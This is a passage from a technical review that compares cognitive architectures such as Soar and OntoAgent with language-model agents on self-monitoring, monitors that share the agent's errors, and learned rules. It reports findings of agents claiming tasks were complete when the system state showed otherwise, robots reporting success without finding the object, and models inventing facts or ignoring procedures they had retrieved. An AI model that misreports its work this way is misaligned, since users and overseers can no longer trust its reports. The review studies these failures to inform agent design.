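This argument holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, so under KnowNo a model with poor self-knowledge asks for help more often but still meets the target success rate. GPT-3.5's scores were poor because it favoured the letters D and E over A and B. It still met the 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

The guarantee is about a rate across many scenarios. It says nothing about any particular one, so the permitted 15% of failures could include every case with a metal bowl. It also depends on four conditions, and it no longer holds if any of them fails:

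- new scenarios come from the same source as the examples, which may stop being true when the robot moves to another house;
- the text that describes the scene to the model includes the relevant objects and identifies them correctly;
- the robot can physically carry out the action;
- the person gives the right answer when asked.

The third condition made a clear difference in tests with a real robot in an office kitchen. With KnowNo, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. Without help, it completed 51%. In a longer task, sorting toy food according to a person's preferences, the robot with KnowNo reached 74% against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials, which may be too many for a robot meant to save people work. Labelling 400 examples for this kind of task took about four hours.

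Fan and Lan classify KnowNo's request for help as a working control rule, because the signal triggers the action automatically. They reserve their highest level for systems that also adjust such a rule based on experience.

### What language models can tell about their own answers

KnowNo works even with poor confidence scores, but good ones spare the user a lot of questions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026) separates two qualities of a confidence score. Calibration is whether answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Sensitivity is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, so its confidence is useless for deciding when to ask the user.

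Van Duijn and colleagues find that language models have a real but uneven ability to monitor themselves. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could assign well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice answers and judge their own answers fairly well. Later training with human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate, and models that state their confidence in words are mostly overconfident. Some evidence suggests that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage with grammar, where models' stated judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

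There is less evidence of control. Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed that they were not, and nothing in the setup compared the reports with that state.

In medicine, a high score on the task can mislead. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found that models with expert-level accuracy in medical exams had trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge, adjusting their confidence, and noticing when a question did not contain enough information to answer it. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) challenges the general conclusion, arguing that a model may have some metacognitive abilities and lack others. It reanalyses the same benchmark with GPT-5.5 and a much smaller model on 1,373 questions, and separates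 four abilities: being more confident when right, noticing that the correct answer is missing from the choices, noticing that nobody could answer, and declining to answer. A hospital that tested only whether a system was more confident when right could still choose one that picks a diagnosis from a list on which every option is wrong.

### The gap between knowing and acting

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is the largest test of the whole path from monitoring to control. It tests 16 models from eight laboratories at four levels: estimating their accuracy in a single subject, applying that estimate to other tasks that need the same skill, predicting their performance on tasks that combine two subjects, and acting on what they know about themselves. Besides asking models to state their confidence, Wang let them bet points on an answer, skip a question, choose the easier of two questions, or hand a question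 to a tool or a person.

On combined tasks, every model averaged above 73% confidence but scored below 54% accuracy. Estimates for one subject also correlated weakly with behaviour on tasks that needed the same skill without naming it, with average correlations from 0.02 to 0.18 across the 11 models in that test.

For the fourth level, Wang used 597 tasks and looked at each model's weak subjects, those in which its accuracy was below its own median. A confident failure is a case in which the model went ahead with a task in a weak subject and got the answer wrong.

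| What the model or the software received | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| The model got only the task | 60.0% |
| The model also got its own accuracy scores | 60.5% |
| The model got its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Software used the scores to hand over work in weak subjects | 14.3% |

The second row shows that telling a model where it is weak made no difference to what it did. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) reads MIRROR as a case of monitoring without control, and argues that most agent frameworks have nothing that would close the gap between the two. The usual retry loop revises one answer but doesn't regulate the rest of the run.

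The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because work that the software handed over could not count as a failure. A fairer measure is how often the whole system got the right answer, which rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with helpers who were right only half the time, and 38.7% of the handovers were unnecessary. Wang's conclusion that only an external constraint works is too strong, since the plain instruction in the third row reduced failures by a statistically significant nine points. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Wang gives 93.7% as the highest rate of confident failure for a model with only the task, but the detailed results list one model at 100%.

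It is uncertain how much of this applies to the newest models. All 16 models in MIRROR date from 2025 or earlier, and only one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a leading proprietary model. Wang cites work by Schmied and colleagues in which reinforcement learning partly closed the gap, so further training may have helped since. Models already differed widely in 2025 on the impossible tasks in Sun and colleagues' planning benchmark. But in Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra presented missing answers as a finding, which is the kind of failure expected from MIRROR's results, though one case cannot establish how often this happens.

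For a developer who cannot retrain the model, the practical option is to put control in the harness. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) does this by directly translating Nelson and Narens's framework. The harness prompts the model for a feeling of knowing before it tries to solve a problem, and a learned rule outside the model uses this and other self-assessments to control the attempts.

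### When the monitor shares the agent's errors

One objection is that a monitor made from the same model as the agent will have the same misconceptions. Suppose an agent gets 20 tasks in 100 wrong, and its monitor misses one error in ten. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, two errors get through. But if half of the 20 errors come from a false belief that the monitor shares, it will miss all ten of those and one of the others, so 11 get through. The monitor's approval may then do harm, because people will check the agent's work less carefully.

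Using a different model for the monitor helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may make the same ones. A developer can measure the benefit by running both on tasks with known answers and counting how many of the agent's errors the monitor approves.

KnowNo offers a better reply because it sets the threshold for the model's own scores by comparing them with correct answers that people supplied. If the model is often confident and wrong in the examples, the threshold drops and the robot asks more often. Shared errors therefore do not break the guarantee, as long as they are no more common in use than in the examples. The software in MIRROR's last condition also relied on a measured record rather than the model's confidence in the current task. When Wang compared the two approaches at the same number of handovers, using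 the model's confidence in each question still left 31.7% confident failures, while using the measured record left none. However, the comparison is biased towards the record because it counts failures only in weak subjects, which are the ones the software hands over.

A monitor built from the same model can still be useful, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A model that cannot work out how to measure 4 litres in the jug puzzle may well detect that a proposed solution ends with 3. If Binder and colleagues are right, a model may even have information about its own likely behaviour that no outside monitor could get.

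The objection also applies to cognitive architectures. In the design of Laird and colleagues, the agent reviews its work with the same rules and memories it used to do the work, so a rule with a missing condition can cause errors in both the work and the review. MIDCA's second loop has its own expectations, which gives it some independence. But it would not have corrected the model of spraying if the agent's camera had missed the dead plant, because the first loop's trace would have contained no discrepancy to explain.

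## Deciding what the language model does in a combined design

MIDCA can diagnose only the failures that its library of explanations covers, and Soar needs rules that somebody has written. A language model could supply much of the missing knowledge. The developer then has to decide when the agent calls the model and how much authority its replies have. The three main arrangements differ most in how far one wrong answer can spread.

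| Role of the model | When the agent calls it | What people can inspect | How far a wrong answer reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of the agent | At every decision | Memories and the trajectory | Usually one run, unless the agent stores the answer |
| Adviser at an impasse | When the rules do not settle a choice | The rules, the query and the reply | Every later situation that matches the stored rule |
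| Author of the rules | Before the agent runs | The whole set of rules | Every situation that matches the rule, unless a test finds the error first |

### The model at the core

In 2023, Sumers and colleagues were the first to describe the first option in general terms, with CoALA. They begin by comparing language models to production rules. A production rule can turn one string of text into another. A language model similarly turns a prompt X into X followed by a continuation Y, though it assigns probabilities to many possible continuations. Since cognitive architectures were built to control production rules, similar controls might work for language models.

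In CoALA, working memory is a data structure that persists between calls to the language model. Ordinary code builds each prompt from part of this memory, then parses the model's reply and writes it back. The agent can act on the outside world or on its own memories. The internal actions, those on memory, are retrieval (reading from long-term memory), reasoning (using the model to update working memory) and learning (writing to long-term memory). In each cycle the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

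A developer can use this plan as a checklist to find steps that a design lacks. ReAct, an early design that alternates written reasoning with actions, proposes an action and then takes it, with no separate step for weighing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, evaluates its proposals and selects among them.

The architecture can also give the model facts it would otherwise lack. *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI* (Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a bus rider who wants to go "downtown", which means the office on weekdays and the gym at weekends. On a Saturday, the architecture retrieves this pattern and adds "gym" to the model's next prompt, so the model searches for the right bus.

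The main advantage of this option is that the agent can handle requests that no rule anticipates. The disadvantage is that the model's parameters, which people cannot read, still determine most choices. Sumers and colleagues also consider it "significantly riskier" for an agent to write to procedural memory than to its other long-term memories, since new code can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

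CoALA is a way to organise designs, and Sumers and colleagues did not test whether following it improves an agent. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* points out that CoALA left open how to build such agents, and it offers more specific plans. One of its examples, the Modular Agentic Planner, uses a language model to run each of six planning modules, including ones that propose actions, predict their results and monitor errors. The planner did well on multi-step puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

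### From an impasse to a stored rule

In the second option, Soar or a similar architecture selects the actions and calls the language model only when its own knowledge is insufficient. *CogRec*, the product recommender, works this way. In its main example, a user likes science fiction and mysteries, and several science-fiction films are tied.

1. Soar registers the tie as an impasse.
2. A "bridge module" turns the contents of working memory into a prompt. A sample prompt, for a tie between *Dune* and *The Godfather*, lists the user's tastes, the films they have seen, the candidates and the cause of the tie: one rule favours *Dune* for its genre and another favours *The Godfather* for its rating. It tells the model to work out what the user wants, choose a film and number its reasons.
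3. The model, DeepSeek-V3, recommends *Blade Runner 2049*. Its reasons are that the user's history suggests a taste for cyberpunk and that the film is cyberpunk.
4. The bridge module turns the two reasons into conditions and the recommendation into an action.
5. Soar's chunking mechanism replaces the particular user, film and genre with variables and stores the result permanently.

In the simplified form that the paper prints, the new rule is roughly: *if the user prefers a genre, and a candidate film belongs to that genre, then propose that film.*

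The reply was about cyberpunk, but this rule covers every genre. It also makes a film a candidate without ranking it above the others, so if two films belong to genres the user likes, both become candidates and the tie returns.

Chunking normally takes a rule's conditions from the facts that Soar's own reasoning used. In CogRec, they come from the reasons in the model's reply, which may not be the reasons that produced the recommendation. A rule learned this way therefore depends on the model's explanation of its choice, although *CogRec* presents its reasoning traces as far more trustworthy than an explanation written after the fact.

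### How a wrong answer becomes a lasting error

Suppose the kitchen robot has a dirty cast-iron pan, and its rules rank the dishwasher and the sink equally. The model recommends the dishwasher because the pan is dirty and made of metal. The robot stores a rule that the dishwasher is best for dirty metal pans, and the pan rusts in the dishwasher.

Next time, the new rule settles the choice, so there is no tie and the robot does not call the model again, even if a better model would now give the right answer. The user may tell the robot that the pan rusted, but storing that fact in semantic memory does not affect the rule, which never checks for it. A developer can remove the rule or add another that prohibits putting cast iron in the dishwasher. Soar removes prohibited candidates before it considers which is best, so the second rule would override the first.

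Storing a language model's answers can leave the average number of errors unchanged, but a stored mistake recurs every time and can do much more damage before anyone finds its cause. If the model is wrong one time in five, independently each time, an agent that asks afresh in 50 similar cases will make about ten mistakes. An agent that stores the first answer and reuses it has an 80% chance of making none and a 20% chance of making 50, which also averages ten.

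The agent could ask three times and store the majority answer. That would lower the chance of a bad rule from 20% to

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10%. The gain would be smaller in practice, since a model that has a false belief about cast iron will tend to repeat it. CogRec describes no check of any kind between the model's reply and permanent storage.

### Checking answers before storing them

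John Laird's group has worked on this problem for several years. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated office robot that learned new tasks from a combination of sources, including its own experience and human instruction. *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (Kirk, Wray and Laird) treats the language model as one such source.

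Kirk, Wray and colleagues present their most developed method, STARS (search tree, analyse, repair and select), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*. The agent retrieves many possible answers, analyses whether each would work in its current situation, and has the model repair those that would not. The model then selects one of the remaining answers. For example, the agent can use its own knowledge to detect that an answer mentioning a dishwasher is useless in a kitchen without one.

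With STARS, agents completed 77 to 94% of tasks after a single learning episode without a person's help, and 100% with it. Helping also became easier, because people mostly had to accept or reject a suggestion the agent had already checked, instead of explaining what to do. However, the agent can only check suggestions against what it knows, so a robot that has no information about rust would accept the suggestion to use the dishwasher.

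Joshi and Ustun (2023), in *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models*, point out that the last step of STARS, in which the language model makes the selection, did not improve task completion. They propose, but did not test, leaving the choice of action to the architecture. It would score several of the model's replies against its memories and treat any suggestion it could not carry out as a new impasse. For example, if the agent did not know how to "clear the table", it would query the model for simpler actions until it reached ones it could perform.

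*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) likewise proposes that a Soar agent check the language model's replies against the agent's knowledge of the situation, although the project had by then done little to connect the agent and the model.

Some bad rules will pass any check, so the agent also needs a way to trace them. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) argues that every lesson an agent learns should link to the run that produced it, because incorrect guidance is otherwise impossible to debug. A combined design would need to store the query, the reply and the model version with each rule. If the pan rusts, a developer can find everything else the robot learned from the same reply.

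### CogRec against its baselines

*CogRec* compares its system with others on three public datasets, two about films and one about local businesses. The table gives the hit rate on MovieLens, a film dataset. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the system's top ten recommendations included the correct next film.

| System | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Soar with about 20 hand-written rules and no language model | 5.1% |
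| SASRec, a conventional recommender | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 29.0% |
| GPT4Rec, another recommender that uses a language model | 29.6% |
| CogRec | 31.2% |

CogRec was the most accurate system on all three datasets. It produced about two more correct lists per hundred than the language model alone, which could matter to a large shop but is a small gain for adding an architecture. Without chunking, CogRec was barely more accurate than the model alone. Chunking also made the system call the model less and less often, which saves money and time.

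DeepSeek-V3 had no stored lessons, so the experiment does not show whether Soar's rules were better than notes in an ordinary harness, which is the most important comparison here. The Soar baseline was also weak, with 20 rules and no learning, while CogRec started with about 500 rules. The experiments measured only the ranking of products. They did not count how many learned rules were wrong, and the claim that CogRec explains its choices well depends on one worked example.

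### Letting the model write the rules in advance

With the third option, the model does its work before the agent starts. People can then test the rules, and the finished agent may not need the model.

The language model can write only a specification of the problem and leave the solving to another system. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) had models turn a description of a type of problem into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning system could then use. For the water jugs puzzle, a specification would state what the jugs hold, what actions are possible and what counts as success. This is shorter and easier to check than a full set of rules for solving the puzzle.

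Writing the rules is harder. In an early trial, Romero and colleagues had ChatGPT write an ACT-R rule telling a bus rider to search only for routes with no transfers and little walking when there is snow and heavy traffic. The rule captured the intention but set the same two restrictions in two places. The repetition is harmless in one rule, but Romero and colleagues doubted that a model could keep a large collection of rules consistent.

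*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added a way to test the rules. One language model writes Soar rules from a description in plain English, using reference material on Soar. Soar runs the rules immediately. A second model call, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests changes. The cycle then repeats, with the best rules so far used as examples for the next attempt.

They used 100 water jug puzzles, with a limit of 500,000 decision cycles per run. The shortest solutions averaged about eight cycles.

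| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|
| A simple hand-written set | 84 | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one example | 55 | 20,344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with NL2GenSym | 86 | 14 |
| Qwen-Max, given one example | 66 | 20,670 |
| Qwen-Max with NL2GenSym | 91 | 16 |

Without an example, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen-Max produced a single set of working rules. Running the rules and criticising the results made a large difference. When Yuan and colleagues removed the critic, the success rate fell by 23 points. The method also found useful strategies. For one puzzle with jugs of 7 and 9 litres, it wrote rules that predict the result of each action and forbid a return to an earlier state.

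The large saving in cycles is less impressive than it looks because the hand-written rules were deliberately basic. The Soar tutorial already contains a rule against returning to earlier states, and adding it would have made the baseline much stronger. NL2GenSym also refined its rules on the same puzzle it was then tested on. The hand-written rules were more dependable on the easier puzzles, solving all 70 outside the hardest group, while the rules from Qwen-Max solved 65 and those from Gemini Flash solved 63. The hand-written rules also served as the method's first example, so NL2GenSym still needed an expert.

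Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated attempts are expensive and that a well-defined puzzle may not represent real work. Soar can run a jug puzzle thousands of times and recognise success immediately. A developer who wants the same feedback on rules for a kitchen needs a simulator that models details such as cast iron rusting.

### Translating code between ACT-R and Soar

*Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* tested a related skill, rewriting a program for one architecture so that it runs on the other. The program only had to count. The researchers made six attempts in each direction, using ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o.

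| Direction | Syntax errors in first drafts | Average rounds of correction | Success after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R to Soar | 67% | 2.5 | 100% |
| Soar to ACT-R | 72% | 2.2 | 100% |

Experts reviewed every draft, explained the mistakes to the model and sometimes corrected the logic themselves. Typical errors included invented names for ACT-R's buffers and incomplete rule conditions. A program was successful if it ran, kept the original logic and counted correctly.

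The figures are rough, since an average above two rounds is hard to reconcile with complete success after two, and 72% cannot be a share of six attempts. The test also had no baseline, such as the time an expert would need to do the translation alone, and the researchers left it to future work to measure how much effort was saved. The test's most useful finding is that specific feedback, such as pointing out a missing buffer condition, often led to a better next draft.

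Both ChatGPT versions are years behind the models of late 2026. Since AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, current models would probably make far fewer syntax errors. But a rule with correct syntax can still lack a necessary condition, as in Zhu and Simmons's example of the robot that keeps picking up the same object.

### How much hand-written knowledge remains

The oldest practical objection to cognitive architectures is that writing their knowledge by hand takes a lot of work. Language models clearly reduce that work. In CogRec, about ten prompt templates per dataset produced the 500 starting rules. One template contains the sample rule "IF a user likes 'Star Wars', THEN recommend 'Blade Runner'". When the researchers replaced the starting rules with five general hand-written ones, accuracy dropped sharply, even though the system could still query the model.

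Much of the saved effort goes into checking the rules. If an expert needed three minutes to read each of 500 rules, the whole set would take 25 hours. That is probably much faster than writing them, but reading rules one at a time does not show how they interact. Soar fires all matching rules in parallel, and 500 rules form nearly 125,000 pairs. Automatic tests help where success is easy to define, as in the jug puzzles. Elsewhere, the developer has to decide which rules matter enough for a person to read.

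Somebody also has to choose the vocabulary of the rules. If the robot's working memory records that a pan is metal but not which metal, no rule can treat cast iron differently, whoever writes it. Sumers and colleagues count this dependence on logical statements as a historical limit. A language model can convert free text into such statements, but it may add errors. When Romero and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of a street with a clock tower in the background, its output included a statement that the tower was to the left of the street.

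So the objection is weaker than it was, especially for common knowledge that is easy to test. It remains strong for specialised work, where the model contains less of the relevant knowledge and few people could find its mistakes.

### What modern agents have already adopted

A developer may not need a complete architecture to get its benefits. The July 2026 review by Fan and Lan examines how deeply modern agents implement each old mechanism. It uses a scale of "migration depth":

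| Level | What the modern system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or name | A component called "reflection" |
| D1 | A function that software can call for a similar purpose | A memory interface |
| D2 | Explicit data and components | A stored record of an intention |
| D3 | A trigger that automatically carries out the control action | KnowNo's request for help |
| D4 | Control that changes with experience | AgeMem, which learns when to store or retrieve memories |

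A separate code records how the old and new mechanisms are related. E1 means the modern source names the architecture it draws on, as CoALA does. E2 means the structures match. E3 means a different structure solves the same problem. E4 means the two merely look alike, with no evidence of borrowing.

For six of the ten historical architectures, Fan and Lan found a modern system that had taken at least one mechanism to the top level. Some agents learn from failed attempts, as Soar does after an impasse, and DyLAN learns which agents to include in a team. Others use test results to revise their methods, but only between trials, whereas MIDCA can do so during a run. BDI, EPIC (which models the timing of human perception and action) and Sigma reached D3. Hearsay-II, an early system in which specialised programs shared partial solutions on a "blackboard", reached only D2.

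These levels describe the best example of one mechanism, so they do not show that the mechanism is common or that an agent has the rest of the architecture. They are also provisional because only one person assigned them.

### Five missing combinations

Fan and Lan found that the individual mechanisms often exist in separate systems but do not work together. They identified six missing combinations and then removed one, because a system called GraSP already had it. GraSP chooses skills according to their past success, checks each step, makes limited repairs and plans again if those fail. Five remained:

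- **Memory:** ACT-R's link between activation, retrieval time and the usefulness of actions.
- **Failure:** an impasse with a specific type, a protected workspace for solving it, and a new rule that keeps only the conditions that made the solution valid.
- **Attention:** competition for a small shared workspace, a broadcast of the winning content to all parts of the agent, and learning from the outcome what to admit next time.
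- **Commitment:** lasting intentions, conditions for reconsidering them, and authority to change method without changing the goal.
- **Uncertainty:** one calibrated estimate that follows a decision through every stage and determines how much checking it gets, and when the agent should interrupt its work or stop.

The review does not include CogRec. CogRec runs on Soar, so it has much of the second combination, but its rules may lack the right conditions, for the reasons given above.

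Fan and Lan treat each combination as a hypothesis and do not claim that the old mechanisms improve performance. They propose testing each combination against the closest modern system with the same model, tools and budget. The failure combination, for instance, would not be worth the overhead if the agent misdiagnosed its problems or repeated its mistakes as often as the modern system did.

For these tests, they suggest a design that divides authority differently from all three options. The model is called regularly, but only makes proposals, and a separate program called the governor selects the action:

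p = LLM(w, i, q) and a = G(x, p)

Here w is the content of the workspace, i the current intention, q any failure the agent is dealing with, and p the model's proposal. The governor G uses the proposal and the agent's whole stored state, x, to select an authorised action, a. In OntoAgent, too, the model does not make the final decision.

In this design, the agent changes its rules for later decisions only after observing the outcome of an action. CogRec, by contrast, stores its new rule before the user has seen the recommendation. Fan and Lan advise developers to leave automatic rule learning until late in the project, once the agent's intentions, uncertainty and failures are recorded outside the prompt. Otherwise the agent may learn shortcuts whose conditions nobody can audit.

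## Comparing the two designs on the same task

In the tests that Fan and Lan propose, a cognitive architecture and a language model would do the same job with the same equipment. Few researchers have tried this with a complete architecture. Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) came close in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, where they replaced the architecture in a working robot with six language models, one at a time.

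### How OntoAgent fetches a thermostat

The robot's control system, HARMONIC, has two layers. The tactical layer moves the robot and runs its safety reflexes. The strategic layer interprets what people say, diagnoses problems and decides what to do. *HARMONIC* (2024) likens this layer to slow, deliberate human reasoning. Any program that accepts the robot's perceptions and returns commands in the right format can serve as the strategic layer.

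Normally that program is OntoAgent, a cognitive architecture that Sergei Nirenburg, Marjorie McShane and their colleagues developed. It keeps its knowledge in four stores. The ontology describes a domain's concepts and the relations between them, such as what can cause an engine to overheat. Scripts describe procedures and the preconditions for each step. The other two stores are an episodic memory and a situation model, which does much the same job as Soar's working memory.

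In the study, the robot helps a ship's mechanic called Daniel:

1. Daniel reports that the engine is overheating. OntoAgent converts his sentence into a formal description and adds a diagnosis to its agenda.
2. A script tells it to search the ontology for causes. It finds two, a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat, and reports them as equally likely.
3. It searches the maintenance log, which shows that the thermostat is too old. Daniel asks the robot to fetch a new one.
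4. OntoAgent makes a plan from its script for fetching and compares what the plan requires with the situation model. Some of the thermostat's identifying features are missing. The gap activates a metascript, a procedure for meeting another plan's preconditions, and the robot asks Daniel for the details.
5. Once Daniel has answered, OntoAgent looks up the location in its episodic memory and sends commands to search for the thermostat, pick it up, return and put it down.

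The fourth step is self-monitoring with control, because the robot does not set off when information is missing. But OntoAgent can detect only gaps that somebody listed as preconditions. *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the architecture "knowledge-centric" because its developers' first priority is to supply knowledge on a large scale.

In the fifth step, OntoAgent also uses a script to choose how the robot travels. It chooses the SEARCH command over WAYPOINT because the script records how the two differ. With SEARCH, the tactical layer looks for the object along the way and stops the robot when it detects one. With WAYPOINT, the robot follows a stored path, and the strategic layer has to watch for the object and send a stop command, which arrives after the robot has driven past.

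### Six language models in the same robot

The replacements were a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The robot sent its perceptions to the model twice a second. Each prompt also contained the instructions, the conversation so far, earlier actions and their results, and a record of objects the robot had seen. The models had the same commands as OntoAgent, with descriptions that explained the difference between SEARCH and WAYPOINT.

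Each model worked under two conditions. In the first, it relied on its own knowledge. In the second, it could also call a tool that returned OntoAgent's procedures in plain English, including an explicit instruction to learn the object's features and location before taking any physical action. Each model completed five trials in each condition, for a total of 60 trials.

| Measure | OntoAgent | Models alone | Models with the procedures |
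|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking what it needed to know | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the thermostat | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes from general knowledge before reading the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Invented facts per trial during diagnosis | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose SEARCH | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

The procedures improved every measure except invented facts, which rose slightly but not by a statistically significant amount. The models expressed uncertainty in 93% of trials with the procedures and 43% without. Daniel would therefore have been wrong to take cautious wording as a sign of fewer invented facts.

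Models chose WAYPOINT in 15 trials and never recovered from it. In most of these trials the model went into a loop or stalled, and in four it reported success without having found the thermostat.

Model size did not predict which models would benefit from the procedures. Haiku 4.5 improved the most, while Gemini 3 Pro read the procedures but did not improve. Opus 4.6 retrieved the procedure for fetching in 80% of its trials but never followed it.

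### Is the fault architectural?

Oruganti and colleagues argue that if a model still fails when it has the same knowledge as OntoAgent, its reasoning must be the cause. They conclude that self-monitoring requires mechanisms that better prompts cannot provide, and that a cognitive architecture should keep authority over decisions.

Part of this is convincing. The trials with Opus 4.6 show that a model can read a written procedure and still not follow it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that language-model agents act without checking. It compared every action with a hidden formal model of the task. Most failed runs of agents acting step by step ended because the agent tried an action whose preconditions did not hold. The agents changed the state of the world far more often than they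 inspected it, and adding a reflective memory or a critic did not help. Some of the models were old, however, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

But OntoAgent gets its scripts automatically with each goal, whereas the models in HARMONIC had to decide to request the knowledge as text, and GPT-5 Mini never did. A harness could insert the right procedure automatically, either all at once or step by step. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested step-by-step delivery with four models and found that it nearly eliminated ungrounded answers in all of them, at 2.1 to 2.9 times the cost.

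The harness was also simple and lacked the kind of control Macedo requires, which works whether or not the model follows its instructions. A few lines of code could have rejected any SEARCH command that named a feature Daniel had not mentioned and the robot had not seen. *GAVEL* (2026) shows how much such code can improve household planning. On their own, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, produced successful plans for 21.8% and 41.2% of tasks. When software checked each plan against a graph of the house, repaired what it could and returned only the remaining errors to the model, the rates rose to 88.8% and 91.8%.

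So the fault may well be in the structure around the model, but the remedy need not be a cognitive architecture. Oruganti and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that adding forced tool calls and extra verification gradually rebuilds what an architecture provides by design, and that the real question is which result is simpler, more reliable and easier to certify. That question is reasonable, but their experiment can't answer it because it has no condition with a better harness.

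OntoAgent's developers also chose measures that favour it. They wrote scripts that cover this scenario and used its own run as the reference, so its perfect scores mean only that it behaved as designed. One measure treats suggesting causes before reading the log as better, but a human mechanic might sensibly read the log first, especially since it contained the decisive fact about the thermostat's age. With the procedures, the models acted before checking in 18 of 30 trials and completed the task in 25, so they succeeded despite acting early in at least 13. Setting off with invented details could still be dangerous on a real ship.

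The conclusion about training has the least support. Oruganti and colleagues reason that if direct instruction fails, training on examples is unlikely to succeed, but they did not train a model. Schmied and colleagues partly closed a similar gap between knowing and acting with reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the conclusion. All six models date from early 2026 or before, and several generations have followed.

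### What five trials can prove

With the procedures, two of the models invented no features in any of their five trials. Suppose such a model has a true failure rate of p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

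p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that invents features almost half the time could pass five trials in a row by luck. Five failures out of five are more informative, because by the same arithmetic they imply a true failure rate of at least 55%. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that some models were unreliable at this task than that any of them was reliable.

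Even these limits may be too generous. The researchers set every model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its replies, so the five runs of each model may be nearly identical. If they are, the 30 trials across six models provide less information than 30 independent trials would, and the reported significance levels overstate the evidence.

OntoAgent is deterministic, so repeating the same errand would add no information. A useful test would run it on a thousand different errands, including some whose preconditions its developers did not foresee.

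### Choosing from fixed options

*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, November 2026) reports a larger comparison on a narrower skill, calling medical and biological research software. The agents built for it do this without generating any text. Their name comes from Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgement. They have no long-term memory and do not learn, so they are not full cognitive architectures, but a fixed program controls each step and a neural network only responds to the program's queries.

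Suppose a researcher asks for an image classifier, trained for 50 rounds on the scans in a certain folder. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It lists every available tool, plus "none of these", and puts the choice to a decision model, a network that returns a probability for each option on a list. If the top two are close, a second question compares them.
2. It then checks whether the chosen tool can do the job, and declines if the probability is below 0.5.
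3. A compiler, which is ordinary code, reads the tool's list of settings and collects possible values from the request, such as the number 50 and the folder's path. For each setting, the decision model picks one of these values or "not specified".
4. If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it with a fixed prompt. Otherwise it runs the tool.

The last step serves the same purpose as OntoAgent's check before fetching the thermostat. The third step prevents the agent from inventing a value, because every option comes from the request, the tool's description, or a fixed rule such as a unit conversion. Tzanis and Klontzas found no invented content in 10,888 calls, but the design guarantees that result. The agents could still choose the wrong value. When a request omitted a required value, each agent substituted another value from the request in two to six of 174 cases.

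Tzanis and Klontzas compared six such agents with nine language models that can run on a single graphics processor, testing each model with reasoning on and off. The main test had 1,952 requests and 157 tools.

| Measure | Best System 1 agent | Best language-model agent on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tool, or correctly declined | 97.0% | 95.2% |
| Filled in the values stated in the request | 97.0% | 97.2% |
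| Got the whole request right | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Calls with an invented value | 0% | 5.5% |

The lead in tool choice is 36 requests. The difference in how often the designs make things up matters more, because a made-up setting in a medical analysis can change the result without any visible error. The most accurate language-model agent made something up in at least 7.4% of its calls, usually a setting the user had not mentioned.

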